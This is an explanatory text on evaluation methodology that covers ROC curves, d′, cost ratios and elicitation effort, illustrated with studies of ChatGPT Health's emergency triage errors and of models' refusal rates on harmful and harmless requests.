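Individual items can be saturated even when the overall rates are not. Suppose a model never refuses half the harmless requests in a test. On the other half, a new prompt raises refusals from 16% to 50%, while refusals of harmful requests rise from 50% to 84%. Without the never-refused requests, d′ is 1 under both prompts. With them, the false-alarm rates are 8% and 25%, and d′ seems to rise from 1.41 to 1.67. The evaluator should therefore use separate runs to identify items that get the same answer at every setting, drop them, and use the same remaining items throughout. Dropping items also changes the level of d′ (from 1.41 to 1 under the first prompt), so the evaluator should use the reduced set to check whether sensitivity moved and report error rates from the full set.

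## A worked case of missed emergencies in a health chatbot

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. From 9 to 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently it told people to seek care, and they reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department at once, which physicians call under-triage. The tool may have failed to recognise the emergencies, or it may have recognised them but required too much certainty before referring anyone. The test's format could also have affected the count.

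### The original test

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which produced 960 responses in total. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether someone close to them had made a misleading remark ("My friend said it's nothing serious"). The prompt required one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

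On the vignettes with a single correct letter, the tool was right 93.0% of the time for B and 76.9% for C, but only 48.4% for D and 35.2% for A. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are rare in training data. One referee, in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), also pointed to the training data. The tool's explanations suggest a more specific fault. In an asthma case, it identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, but then wrote that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. The researchers concluded that developers need to improve emergency detection to account for how an illness is likely to progress.

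Errors at both ends of the scale involve more than one threshold. Four letters require three cut-offs, and the one between A and B seems to be too low and the one between C and D too high. Only the cut-off between C and D affects emergency referrals. None of the 128 responses to the mildest cases recommended the emergency department, so the over-triage of those cases adds nothing to the false-alarm rate for D.

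### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to find out whether the tool's diagnostic ability or its readiness to refer was at fault. They could no longer query the version that had failed, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered it. They also tested GPT-5.4, two Claude models (Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. With three reasoning settings for each model, that made 18 configurations. The analysis had five steps:

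1. Ask the model for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now, without mentioning costs or decisions.
2. In a separate query, ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
3. Compare the probabilities with the physicians' labels and draw an ROC curve.
4. Compare the decisions with the model's own probabilities and work out what cost ratio they imply.
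5. Repeat the decision query with a stated cost ratio, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 for a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral.

The fourth step uses a method from *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) to find the error weights that best explain a model's choices given its stated beliefs. The method fits a logistic curve to the yes-or-no decisions, with the stated probability as the predictor. If t is the probability at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, inverting the earlier threshold formula gives (1 − t)/t as the implied weight of a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral. A model that starts referring patients at a probability of 1/6 behaves as though a missed emergency were five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while one that waits until 0.8 behaves as though it were a quarter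 as bad.

The implied ratio is only as meaningful as the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability of needing emergency care to patients of whom 10% turn out to need it, and refers everyone at or above 30%. Its implied ratio is 2.3, but the ratio calculated from the true frequency is 9. Yamin and colleagues found most of the models poorly calibrated, so the recovered ratios describe how a model's decisions relate to its own probability estimates and don't show that anyone chose those priorities.

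### What the curves and the stated costs showed

For the main comparison, the researchers left out the 384 responses to cases for which the physicians had accepted either C or D, leaving 64 responses to emergencies and 512 to other cases. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The researchers drew curves for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 at high reasoning, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. When no priorities were stated, the models other than GPT-5-mini caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Because all the models ranked the cases well, Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals.

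Stating a cost ratio moved most models in the intended direction. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range, as did GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly moved. Both Claude models moved the right way but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. This worked better than Moon's approach of telling much smaller models a confidence threshold, which hardly changed how often they abstained. However, the instructions were very explicit. In one example, a missed emergency costs 10, an unnecessary visit costs 1, and the model has to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. A vaguer instruction to be cautious might work less well.

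With stated ratios of five or ten, GPT-5-mini with reasoning reportedly caught "roughly 50%" more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. The paper doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, or whether the baseline is the deployed tool or GPT-5-mini's own default. From the tool's 48%, a relative increase would give 72% and a percentage-point increase would give 98%.

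The published AUROCs suggest that the reported gains are percentage points rather than relative increases. If an operator may choose at random between two thresholds, any curve with an AUROC of 0.95 reaches a hit rate of at least 75% at a 10% false-alarm rate. The 72% implied by a relative increase would therefore lie below GPT-5-mini's own curve. In a second analysis, which counted the C-or-D cases as emergencies, the tool caught 42% at an 8% false-alarm rate, and the reported gain was "roughly 30%". The result would be 72% if the gain is in percentage points and 55% if it is relative. Equal-variance curves with the AUROCs reported there (0.88 to 0.94) would reach 60% to 79% at that false-alarm rate, which again fits percentage points better. This is only an inference, because it assumes that the prompted decisions stay close to the model's curve and that the gains are measured from the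 tool's results.

### Why a threshold explains only part of the failure

Catching many more emergencies with no more false alarms suggests that the starting point was below the curve, as with the GPT-4 code that failed because of its formatting marks. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. By the calculation above, the shortfall is at least 27 percentage points, which a change of threshold can't explain.

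The tool's false-alarm rate also makes it hard to describe the tool as simply reluctant to refer. Its rate was about 10%. The lowest rate among the other models was close to that, at 12%, and the model with that rate caught at least 94% of the emergencies. Assuming equal variances, the tool's d′ is 1.2. The other models have a d′ of at least 2.1 at their default settings, even if the lowest hit rate in the published range is paired with the highest false-alarm rate.

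When the researchers stated no priorities, every configuration they tested, including GPT-5-mini, had an implied ratio that gave more weight to missed emergencies. If unstated priorities alone had caused the tool's behaviour, GPT-5-mini should have behaved in much the same way. Miscalibrated probabilities could explain some of the difference between the two, since even a low threshold can miss many emergencies when the estimated probabilities are too low. The product might also have added something that the bare model lacked, but OpenAI has not disclosed the product's system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration.

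The comparison is indirect in other ways too. ChatGPT Health's decisions agreed more closely with those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning than with any other model's, which supports the choice of reference model but doesn't show that the two systems are the same. The questions also differed, because ChatGPT Health had to choose among four lettered options, with C meaning a doctor's appointment within two days, while the models in the reanalysis could only answer yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency department. Someone who thinks a patient should be seen today might answer C to the first question and "yes" to the second.

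### Sixty-four emergencies from four vignettes

The 64 emergency responses come from just four vignettes in 16 variants each. The vignettes describe two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin), each with and without objective findings. The published percentages give the misses for each vignette:

| Vignette | Missed by ChatGPT Health (of 16) |
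|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 |
| Asthma, with findings | 13 |
| DKA, with findings | 5 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 |

The 52% under-triage rate is therefore an average of 88% for asthma and 16% for DKA. If the 64 responses were independent, its standard error would be about 6 percentage points. Treating the four vignettes as the sample gives about 22 points, though this is rough because the vignettes cover only two illnesses. The average also depends on which emergencies are in the test. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Adding those to the 64 would raise its hit rate from 48% to 83%.

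The AUROC, which compares every emergency with every non-emergency, has the same weakness. There are 32,768 pairs of responses, but the 512 non-emergency responses come from 32 vignettes, so there are only 128 pairs of vignettes. If all variants of a vignette got the same score, ranking one emergency below six of the 32 non-emergencies would lower the AUROC from 1 to 0.95, and ranking it below one would lower it to 0.99. The whole range reported for the four models could result from how each ranked a single asthma case. The variants add some information because they are not exact copies, as the mixed results for DKA with findings show. But confidence intervals that treat them as separate cases will be too narrow, and resampling whole vignettes would widen them.

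The choice of non-emergencies probably raised the AUROC too. Half of the 32 vignettes had A or B as their only correct answer, and the cases on the border between C and D were left out. When Yamin and colleagues put the border cases back, they had 640 emergency responses from 40 vignettes, a much better sample size. However, 448 of those responses were to cases in which the physicians were unsure that the patient needed the emergency department. Answering C to such a case counts as missing an emergency in this analysis, although it counted as correct in the original test. The tool came closer to GPT-5-mini's curve on this larger set, but the set partly measures how people resolve a real disagreement about urgency.

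### The answer format as a rival explanation

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test itself produced much of the reported failure rate. They ran the 60 original vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the variant with a white male patient, no misleading remark and no obstacle to care. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers to letters. On the four emergency vignettes, the numbers of responses that recommended the emergency department were:

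| Vignette | Original prompt | Patient's wording, free-text answer | Patient's wording, one-letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with findings | 12/12 | 12/12 | 12/12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12/12 | 3/12 or 6/12, depending on the judge | 12/12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 12/12 | 7/12 or 8/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4/12 | 0/12 | 2/12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

When the researchers kept the original wording but removed the instructions on how to answer, the under-triage rate was 35%. The judges scored all the under-triaged free-text answers as C. For the DKA case with symptoms only, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so a plan that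 might send the patient to hospital within the hour could count as under-triage. OpenAI raised a related objection in the Digital Health News article *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, saying that the original study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

These results show that the answer format matters, but they don't explain why ChatGPT Health failed. It had answered with letters, the format in which the six models had their lowest under-triage rates. But letters can also increase under-triage. On an asthma case that the researchers had devised themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25, while two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. The results therefore don't show whether the letter format raised or lowered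 ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that the tool itself missed only one of the four emergencies in the variant they used, and they consider this 25% a fairer comparison than 52%. But that variant is an unusually favourable sample of the tool's behaviour, because it includes the only one of the 16 symptom-only asthma responses in which the tool recommended the emergency department.

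Their challenge to the asthma label is more damaging to the headline figure. A physician who reviewed answers for them did not agree that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. If C were also acceptable, 28 of the tool's 33 misses would disappear, leaving 5 in the 32 DKA responses. This is one physician's opinion against that of three who agreed closely with each other. Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care in either case.

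In the format experiment, the models wrote a new answer in each format, so a difference between formats may come from a change in the advice or in how it was scored. The researchers recognise this limitation, and they withdrew an earlier title that attributed the failures to format instead of capability.

Evidence from inside smaller models suggests that the failures may arise between assessing a case and answering. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports results from probes on three open models. Applied to the activations over the patient's description, the probes identified cases that might need emergency care with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, with no significant difference between answer formats. At the last token before a letter answer, the AUROC was 0.87 and 0.84 for two Gemma models and 0.53, close to chance, for Qwen3-8B.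 Yet Qwen3-8B got 75% of the letter answers right, so it must have used information about urgency that this probe missed. Altering the features associated with the format in one of the Gemma models changed at most 2 of 60 answers. The study therefore found a correlate of the format effect but didn't establish a cause, and it didn't test GPT-5-mini.

### The remedy depends on the explanation

If ChatGPT Health could not recognise these emergencies, its developer would have to make it better at detecting them, as Ramaswamy and colleagues propose. If its threshold was too high, it might be enough to tell it how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed emergency. Yamin and colleagues also suggest that a hospital could use a sample of cases reviewed by its own doctors to find the probability threshold that best meets that tradeoff, then apply it outside the model. This would compensate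 for consistent miscalibration, but four emergency vignettes are far too few to set such a threshold.

To close the gap below the curve, OpenAI could remove the product's instructions and safeguards one at a time, keeping the questions fixed, and look for a change that catches more emergencies without more false alarms. Rewording a prompt can raise or lower accuracy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a prompt asking models to separate how serious an illness is from how soon the patient must see a doctor. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on all 60 vignettes was 90% with the prompt, compared with 74% for free-text answers without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67% with the prompt and 81% without it. The scores with the prompt come from a single run per case, and each model would need its own test.

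If the format or the label caused the failures, retraining the model to match the test could make its advice worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues instead want evaluators to compare the model's letter answers with its free-text answers on the same cases, and to let the model ask questions that have scripted answers. In their test, about 60% of the free-text responses made going to hospital depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading. A conversation would show whether the model sends the patient to hospital once it has that information.

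Trying the stated costs and the different answer formats on ChatGPT Health itself would separate these explanations far better than using a substitute model, but it is too late to do this for the January version. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the original team plans to test updated versions. If a later version catches the asthma cases, that result alone won't show whether OpenAI changed the model, its threshold or the instructions around it.

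## Deciding whether one curve is better than another

Once an evaluator has several operating points for each of two models, the comparison can come out in four ways. One curve may dominate the other, meaning it is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. The curves may cross, so that each model is better over part of the range. The data may be too noisy to support either conclusion. Or the evaluator may have tested the models at such different settings that their false-alarm rates do not overlap.

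| Result | Evidence needed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One curve dominates | Hit rate at least as high at every false-alarm rate, and clearly higher at some | Prefer that model, whatever the costs of the errors |
| The curves cross | Each model clearly ahead somewhere | Choose by cost ratio and base rate |
| Undecided | The likely range of the difference includes a useful gain and a useful loss | Test more cases, or report no ranking |
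| No shared range | No false-alarm rate within both sets of measurements | Run one model at a new setting |

### Mixing two settings

These comparisons all require an estimate of what a model can do between its measured points. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests (its hit rate) and 4% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate) at a lenient setting, and 90% and 24% at a cautious one. If the operator applies the cautious setting to a random quarter of requests, the hit rate is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 90, or 67.5%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 24, or 9%. Both rates are averages with the same weights, so the resulting point lies a quarter of the way along the straight line from the lenient setting to the cautious one. Varying that share from zero to one gives every point on the line.

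A third setting with a hit rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 9% would fall below that line, so the operator would never need it. Dropping all such settings and joining the rest with straight lines gives the ROC convex hull. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett (2001) prove that some corner of the hull has the lowest expected cost for any cost ratio and any mix of cases.

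Evaluators should credit a model with the hull only if its operator would actually mix settings. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) warns that taking the hull inflates a classifier's performance, although someone can modify the classifier to reach it. Mixing is weaker in practice for a chatbot because a user can repeat a request. If the lenient setting answers a harmful request and the cautious one refuses it, the mixture above refuses a single attempt 25% of the time but refuses three attempts in a row less than 2% of the time.

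### Matching one error rate

A matched comparison has four steps:

1. Choose a false-alarm rate that suits the intended use, before looking at the results.
2. Bring each model to that rate with a threshold or another setting, mixing two settings if none gives the exact value.
3. Compare the hit rates on the same cases.
4. Repeat at other false-alarm rates that both models reach.

Small mismatches in the second step can change a ranking. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' tests of AI judges, Nemotron 3 Nano had a slightly higher hit rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (44.7% against 40.8%) but nearly three times the false-alarm rate (9.4% against 3.2%). Flagging a random 6.4% of the edits that Gemini had left alone would raise its false-alarm rate to Nemotron's and its hit rate to about 44.6%, making the two practically equal. Discarding two thirds of Nemotron's flags at random would lower its false-alarm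 rate to about Gemini's, but its hit rate would fall to about 15%. Another threshold may give Nemotron a higher hit rate than that at a similar false-alarm rate, but these two points favour Gemini, even though its published hit rate is lower.

### When the curves cross

Provost and Fawcett illustrate a crossing with 100 cases, half of them positive. In terms of refusals, model P recognises 20 of the 50 harmful requests and ranks them as most harmful, but orders the other 80 requests at random. Model Q recognises 20 of the 50 harmless requests and ranks them as least harmful, but orders the rest at random. P can therefore catch 40% of harmful requests with no false alarms, and its curve runs straight from there to the point where P refuses everything. Q's curve runs straight from the point where Q refuses nothing to a hit rate of 100% at a false-alarm rate of 60%. The curves cross at a false-alarm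 rate of 37.5%, where each model refuses 50 requests.

Choosing between P and Q requires a cost ratio and a base rate. Let r be the cost of a miss when a false alarm costs 1, π the share of requests that are harmful, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The expected cost per request is

π × r × (1 − H) + (1 − π) × F.

Two operating points cost the same when the slope of the line joining them, (H₂ − H₁)/(F₂ − F₁), equals (1 − π)/(πr). For 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the cheapest settings are:

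| Cost of a miss | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refuse only the recognised harmful requests: 300 | Refuse nothing: 500 |
| 9 | Refuse only the recognised harmful requests: 540 | Refuse all but the recognised harmless requests: 540 |
| 20 | Refuse everything: 900 | Refuse all but the recognised harmless requests: 540 |

P has the lower expected loss when a miss is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and Q has the lower expected loss above that. The break-even ratio is (1 − π)/π, so it would be 1 if half the requests were harmful and 99 if only 1% were. The choice between P and Q therefore depends on the base rate as well as on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

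An operator who can run both models can also combine them, using P's 20 refusals for a random half of the requests and Q's 80 refusals for the other half. This gives a hit rate of 70% at a false-alarm rate of 30%, where P alone would reach 58% and Q alone 50%. The combined hull describes a system made from both models, so an evaluator shouldn't credit either model with it.

Provost, Fawcett and a colleague compared several learning methods on ten datasets and found that crossings were common. A single method dominated on only one of them. On a dataset about roads, a simple method called naive Bayes was best for slopes below 0.38, and an ensemble of decision trees was best above that. With a base rate of 10%, naive Bayes would be the better choice whenever a miss was more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. On another dataset, the best method changed six times as the slope increased,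 although sampling noise may account for some of the narrower ranges. These were small classifiers from the 1990s, so the results don't show how often the curves of current language models cross.

### What a summary area hides

P and Q both have an AUROC of 0.70, so it doesn't show how they differ. If Q recognised 25 harmless requests instead of 20, its AUROC would rise to 0.75, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, P would still catch 43% of harmful requests and Q only 10%. A developer who tolerates few needless refusals would then choose the wrong model by picking the higher AUROC. Averaging the hit rate over only the relevant false-alarm rates avoids this mistake. For rates from 0% to 10%, P's average is 43% and Q's is 10%.

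Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, object to the area more generally, arguing that it weighs misses against false alarms differently for different classifiers. Their alternative, the H measure, applies one distribution of cost ratios to every classifier. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that defenders of the area reject Hand's distribution as unnatural and prefer a measure that doesn't require guessing at costs. An evaluator who knows the approximate cost ratio and base rate needs neither measure and can compare expected costs directly.

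When a comparison involves three or more error rates, researchers sometimes use a hypervolume, the equivalent of an area in higher dimensions, to measure the region between a model's points and a reference point that stands for the worst acceptable result. The choice of reference point can decide the ranking, even with two error rates. Suppose one model misses 40% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, while another misses 10% and refuses 50%. With a reference point of 100% on both rates, the areas are 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 and 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, so the first model ranks higher. If the worst acceptable miss rate is lowered to 50%, the areas become 0.095 and 0.20, and the second model ranks higher.

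### Measured ranges that do not overlap

Suppose an evaluator has measured one model at false-alarm rates of up to 5% and another only at 20% and 40%. The simplest way to compare them is to run one at a new setting within the other's range. If that is impossible, the convexity of the hull still limits the shape of the missing part of a curve.

For example, suppose the second model's best hit rates are 80% at a false-alarm rate of 20% and 90% at 40%. Extending the line through these points down to a false-alarm rate of 5% gives a hit rate of 72.5%, the most the model could reach there. If it could do better, randomly mixing that setting with the one at 40% would give a hit rate above its best of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Randomly discarding three quarters of the model's refusals at the 20% setting cuts both rates to a quarter, so it can reach a hit rate of at least 20% at a false-alarm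 rate of 5%. The first model is better at 5% if its hit rate there is above 72.5%, and worse if it is below 20%. Anything in between leaves the comparison undecided. The upper limit holds only if the evaluator found the second model's best settings at 20% and 40%.

### Sampling error and the best-looking point

When two models are tested on the same cases, a sample that happens to be hard or easy tends to affect both. Suppose both models refuse 5% of harmless requests, and of 200 harmful requests the first refuses 170 and the second 160, with 155 in common. Treating the results as separate samples gives the five-point gap a standard error of 3.8 points, so it could easily be chance. But the models disagree on only 20 requests, of which the first refuses 15 and the second refuses 5. Pairing the results by request reduces the standard error to 2.2 points and gives a 95% interval of about 1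 to 9 points.

A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two models' curves at a chosen false-alarm rate. The evaluator draws cases at random from the original set, with replacement, and uses the same draw for both models. They reset both thresholds to give the chosen false-alarm rate within that draw, record the difference in hit rates, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. Keeping the original thresholds would ignore the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate.

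If several cases come from one source, the evaluator should resample sources instead of cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues resampled base sentences because several of their edits could share one. At the matched settings, their judges caught 38% of edits that widened what a claim covered and 26% of edits that only stated the claim more firmly. The interval for that difference was 5 to 19 points.

Dominance is a claim about the whole range of false-alarm rates, so an interval at one rate can't establish it. Making twenty separate comparisons also increases the probability that at least one will show a lead by chance. A stricter method uses the bootstrap draws to build one band around the entire difference between the curves. Showing dominance requires a band that stays on one side of zero, or at least never falls below it by more than a margin set in advance. Showing that the curves cross requires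 a band that is clearly above zero in one region and clearly below it in another.

Picking the best setting on the test data makes its score optimistic, as noted earlier for thresholds, and confidence intervals don't correct this. If ten settings all have a true hit rate of 80% and each is tested on a separate sample of 100 harmful requests, the best score will be about 86% on average. With 5 settings it is about 85%, and with 30 it is about 88%, so trying more settings for one model than for another (the subject of the next section) can make two identical models appear more than three points apart. Testing all the settings on the same requests usually reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. A convex hull has the same problem, since it keeps points that scored high by chance. Measuring the chosen settings on fresh cases removes this bias.

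Even then, the error rates can change on new data. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested seven vision-language models on detecting unsafe inputs, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on training data. On the test data, the rate was about 6%. The study also shows that a method's advantage can depend on how the competing method was tuned. For all seven models, averaging the scores from several prompts gave a higher hit rate than the single prompt with the best probability estimates. But when the researchers chose the single prompt for its performance at the target false-alarm rate, it caught 30.7% of unsafe inputs with 5.9% false alarms, against 29.7% and 6.0% for averaging.

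### A loss that disappeared when researchers reset the threshold

A developer who retrains a model but keeps its old threshold can mistake a shift in the scores for a loss of ability. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reads a description of a robot arm about to push a cube past a protected object, then assigns probabilities to 12 outcomes. Nine of these involve dropping the cube or touching the object and count as hazards. The robot pushes the cube only if the total hazard probability is at or below a threshold.

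The researchers then trained the model on comparisons, in which a judge picks whichever of two outcomes is closer to what happened. They used the Bradley-Terry objective, the basis of many methods for training language models on human preferences, which rewards the model for giving the winning outcome a higher probability than the losing one. An outcome that never occurs can still win if it is closer to the real result than its rival, so this training raised the probability of outcomes that never happened, including some hazards. Training that used the same comparisons but took the judge's rule into account avoided this distortion.

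| Model | False rejections | False approvals | Points at the old threshold (0.23) | Points at its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.21 | 13.21 (0.23) |
| Bradley-Terry, run 1 | 12.8% | 0% | 10.26 | 13.37 (0.46) |
| Bradley-Terry, run 2 | 13.2% | 0% | 10.28 | 13.06 (0.42) |
| Rule-aware, run 1 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 13.44 | 12.65 (0.18) |
| Rule-aware, run 2 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 13.44 | 13.31 (0.22) |

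(Points are per 100 decisions. A successful push earns 1, a hazard costs 3 and a rejected push earns 0. Both error rates are shares of all pushes at the old threshold.)

At the old threshold, Bradley-Terry training scored about 3.2 points lower than rule-aware training. False rejections increased and false approvals disappeared, which suggests a move along a curve. Resetting the thresholds on separate layouts removed the deficit, supporting that explanation. Shi and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry training had distorted the sizes of the hazard probabilities but largely preserved how they ranked the pushes.

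There are several exceptions. When the model had to choose the best of three pushes or none, which involved no threshold, Bradley-Terry training still did 4.7 and 5.9 points worse than rule-aware training. It had inflated the hazard probabilities unevenly across the pushes in a layout, and a new threshold can't correct that. When the penalty for a hazard was 9 instead of 3, the Bradley-Terry model with the old threshold did 5.1 to 6.0 points better than the rule-aware one, because its excessive caution happened to be useful.

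Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that had fallen below the table top but still ended up on the table. Without them, the average loss was only 0.6 points at the old threshold, but still 1.6 points in the choice between pushes. Resetting a threshold also requires the true frequencies of the outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. The study covers one small model and one simulated task, so its figures don't show how often preference training has this effect on chatbots.

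### Fairness methods at the same constraint level

A much larger study shows how comparing methods at different operating points can affect a research literature. A classifier may have different error rates for different demographic groups, and researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the gap. The simplest, called postprocessing, leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. Many later papers reported improving on it by changing the training data or training process.

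Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two faults in such comparisons. Researchers usually made postprocessing equalise the error rates exactly, while the newer methods left some gap and so had an easier task. The methods also started from models of different accuracy. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt first chose new group thresholds for every model to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good a model's scores are once the fairness constraint is removed. They then took the most accurate model and postprocessed it to meet each permitted gap between the groups, in steps of one percentage point.

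Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, in 11 scenarios from six datasets. At every permitted gap, the postprocessed model matched or beat all the others within 95% bootstrap intervals. They chose the models and thresholds on validation data and measured the results on separate test data, so selecting models that scored well by chance can't explain the result.

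Fairness methods sometimes produced better scores. On three of the five datasets in the main experiment, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Its advantage came from its scores, and group thresholds could then set any desired gap. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, where standard methods probably come close to the best possible scores. Other researchers have constructed cases in which postprocessing is not optimal. A match within the intervals also doesn't rule out small advantages, especially on the smallest dataset, where the intervals were widest.

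### Catching up with the frontier

Comparing models from two periods can also show whether a developer caught up with the best existing models or improved along with them. Economists who study productivity separate the two with the Malmquist index. Suppose that at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a developer's model caught 60% of harmful requests last year, when the best known model caught 80%. This year the figures are 81% and 90%. The developer's model went from 75% to 90% of the best result, a catching-up factor of 1.2, while the best result improved by a factor of 1.125. The product of the two factors is 1.35, the model's total improvement from 60% to 81%. If the false-alarm rate also changes, the full index measures the improvement in the best result at both the old and new false-alarm rates and takes the geometric mean.

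The split between progress from the frontier and progress from catching up depends on what the evaluator counts. If the evaluator counts misses, the developer's model improved from 40% to 19% and the best known model from 20% to 10%. The frontier's factor is then 2 and the catching-up factor only about 1.05, so nearly all of the same progress now seems to come from the frontier.

The index also does not capture some distinctions that matter for AI models. It compares operating points, so catching up may mean that the developer trained a model with a better curve or fixed a prompt that had limited the old model. Economists also estimate the frontier from the best producers they observe, which for AI models gives only a lower bound on the training frontier. If a laboratory releases a better model using methods that were already available the year before, the index shows the frontier moving,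 although only the known part of it has changed.

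## Giving each model the same elicitation effort

An evaluator who tries thirty prompts on one model and three on another will probably find a better curve for the first, even if the two are equally good. The best result found so far is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts. Elicitation effort is everything an evaluator uses to get that result, including prompts, tools, computing time and tuning trials. If one model gets more of it than another, the resulting difference in performance can look just like a shift of the curve.

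### The expected best result for a given budget

Suppose five prompts give a model hit rates of 50%, 52%, 55%, 60% and 70%, all at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Without a fixed false-alarm rate, the search would favour prompts that made the model respond to everything.) One prompt picked at random gives 57.4% on average. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, provide a formula for the average result when an evaluator tries n random settings and keeps the best:

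E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

V is the score of a randomly chosen setting, and the sum runs over the observed scores v. The best of n tries is no higher than v only if every try is, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The bracket is therefore the probability that the best score is exactly v. For three tries:

| Score v | P(V ≤ v)³ | P(V < v)³ | Chance that v is the best | v × chance |
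|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 52 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 2.91 |
| 55 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 0.152 | 8.36 |
| 60 | 0.512 | 0.216 | 0.296 | 17.76 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 34.16 |

The last column adds up to 63.6. Two extra tries raise the expected result by about six points although the model is unchanged, and ten tries would bring it to 68.9. This gain would remain on fresh test cases because some prompts really are better than others. If it came from picking the luckiest of several noisy scores, fresh cases would remove it.

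The number of tries can also change which model scores higher. If a second model scores 59, 60, 60, 61 and 62 with its five prompts, its expected best is 60.4 with one try and 61.3 with three. It leads the first model by three points with one try but trails it by more than two points with three tries.

Dodge's team found real cases of this among text classifiers, where each try meant training a classifier with randomly chosen settings. In classifying sentences by sentiment, logistic regression (a simple statistical method) had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with fewer than about 10 tries, but lower with more. Another experiment compared three ways of representing words. One was best with less than two hours of computing, another between about six hours and a day, and the third with ten days.

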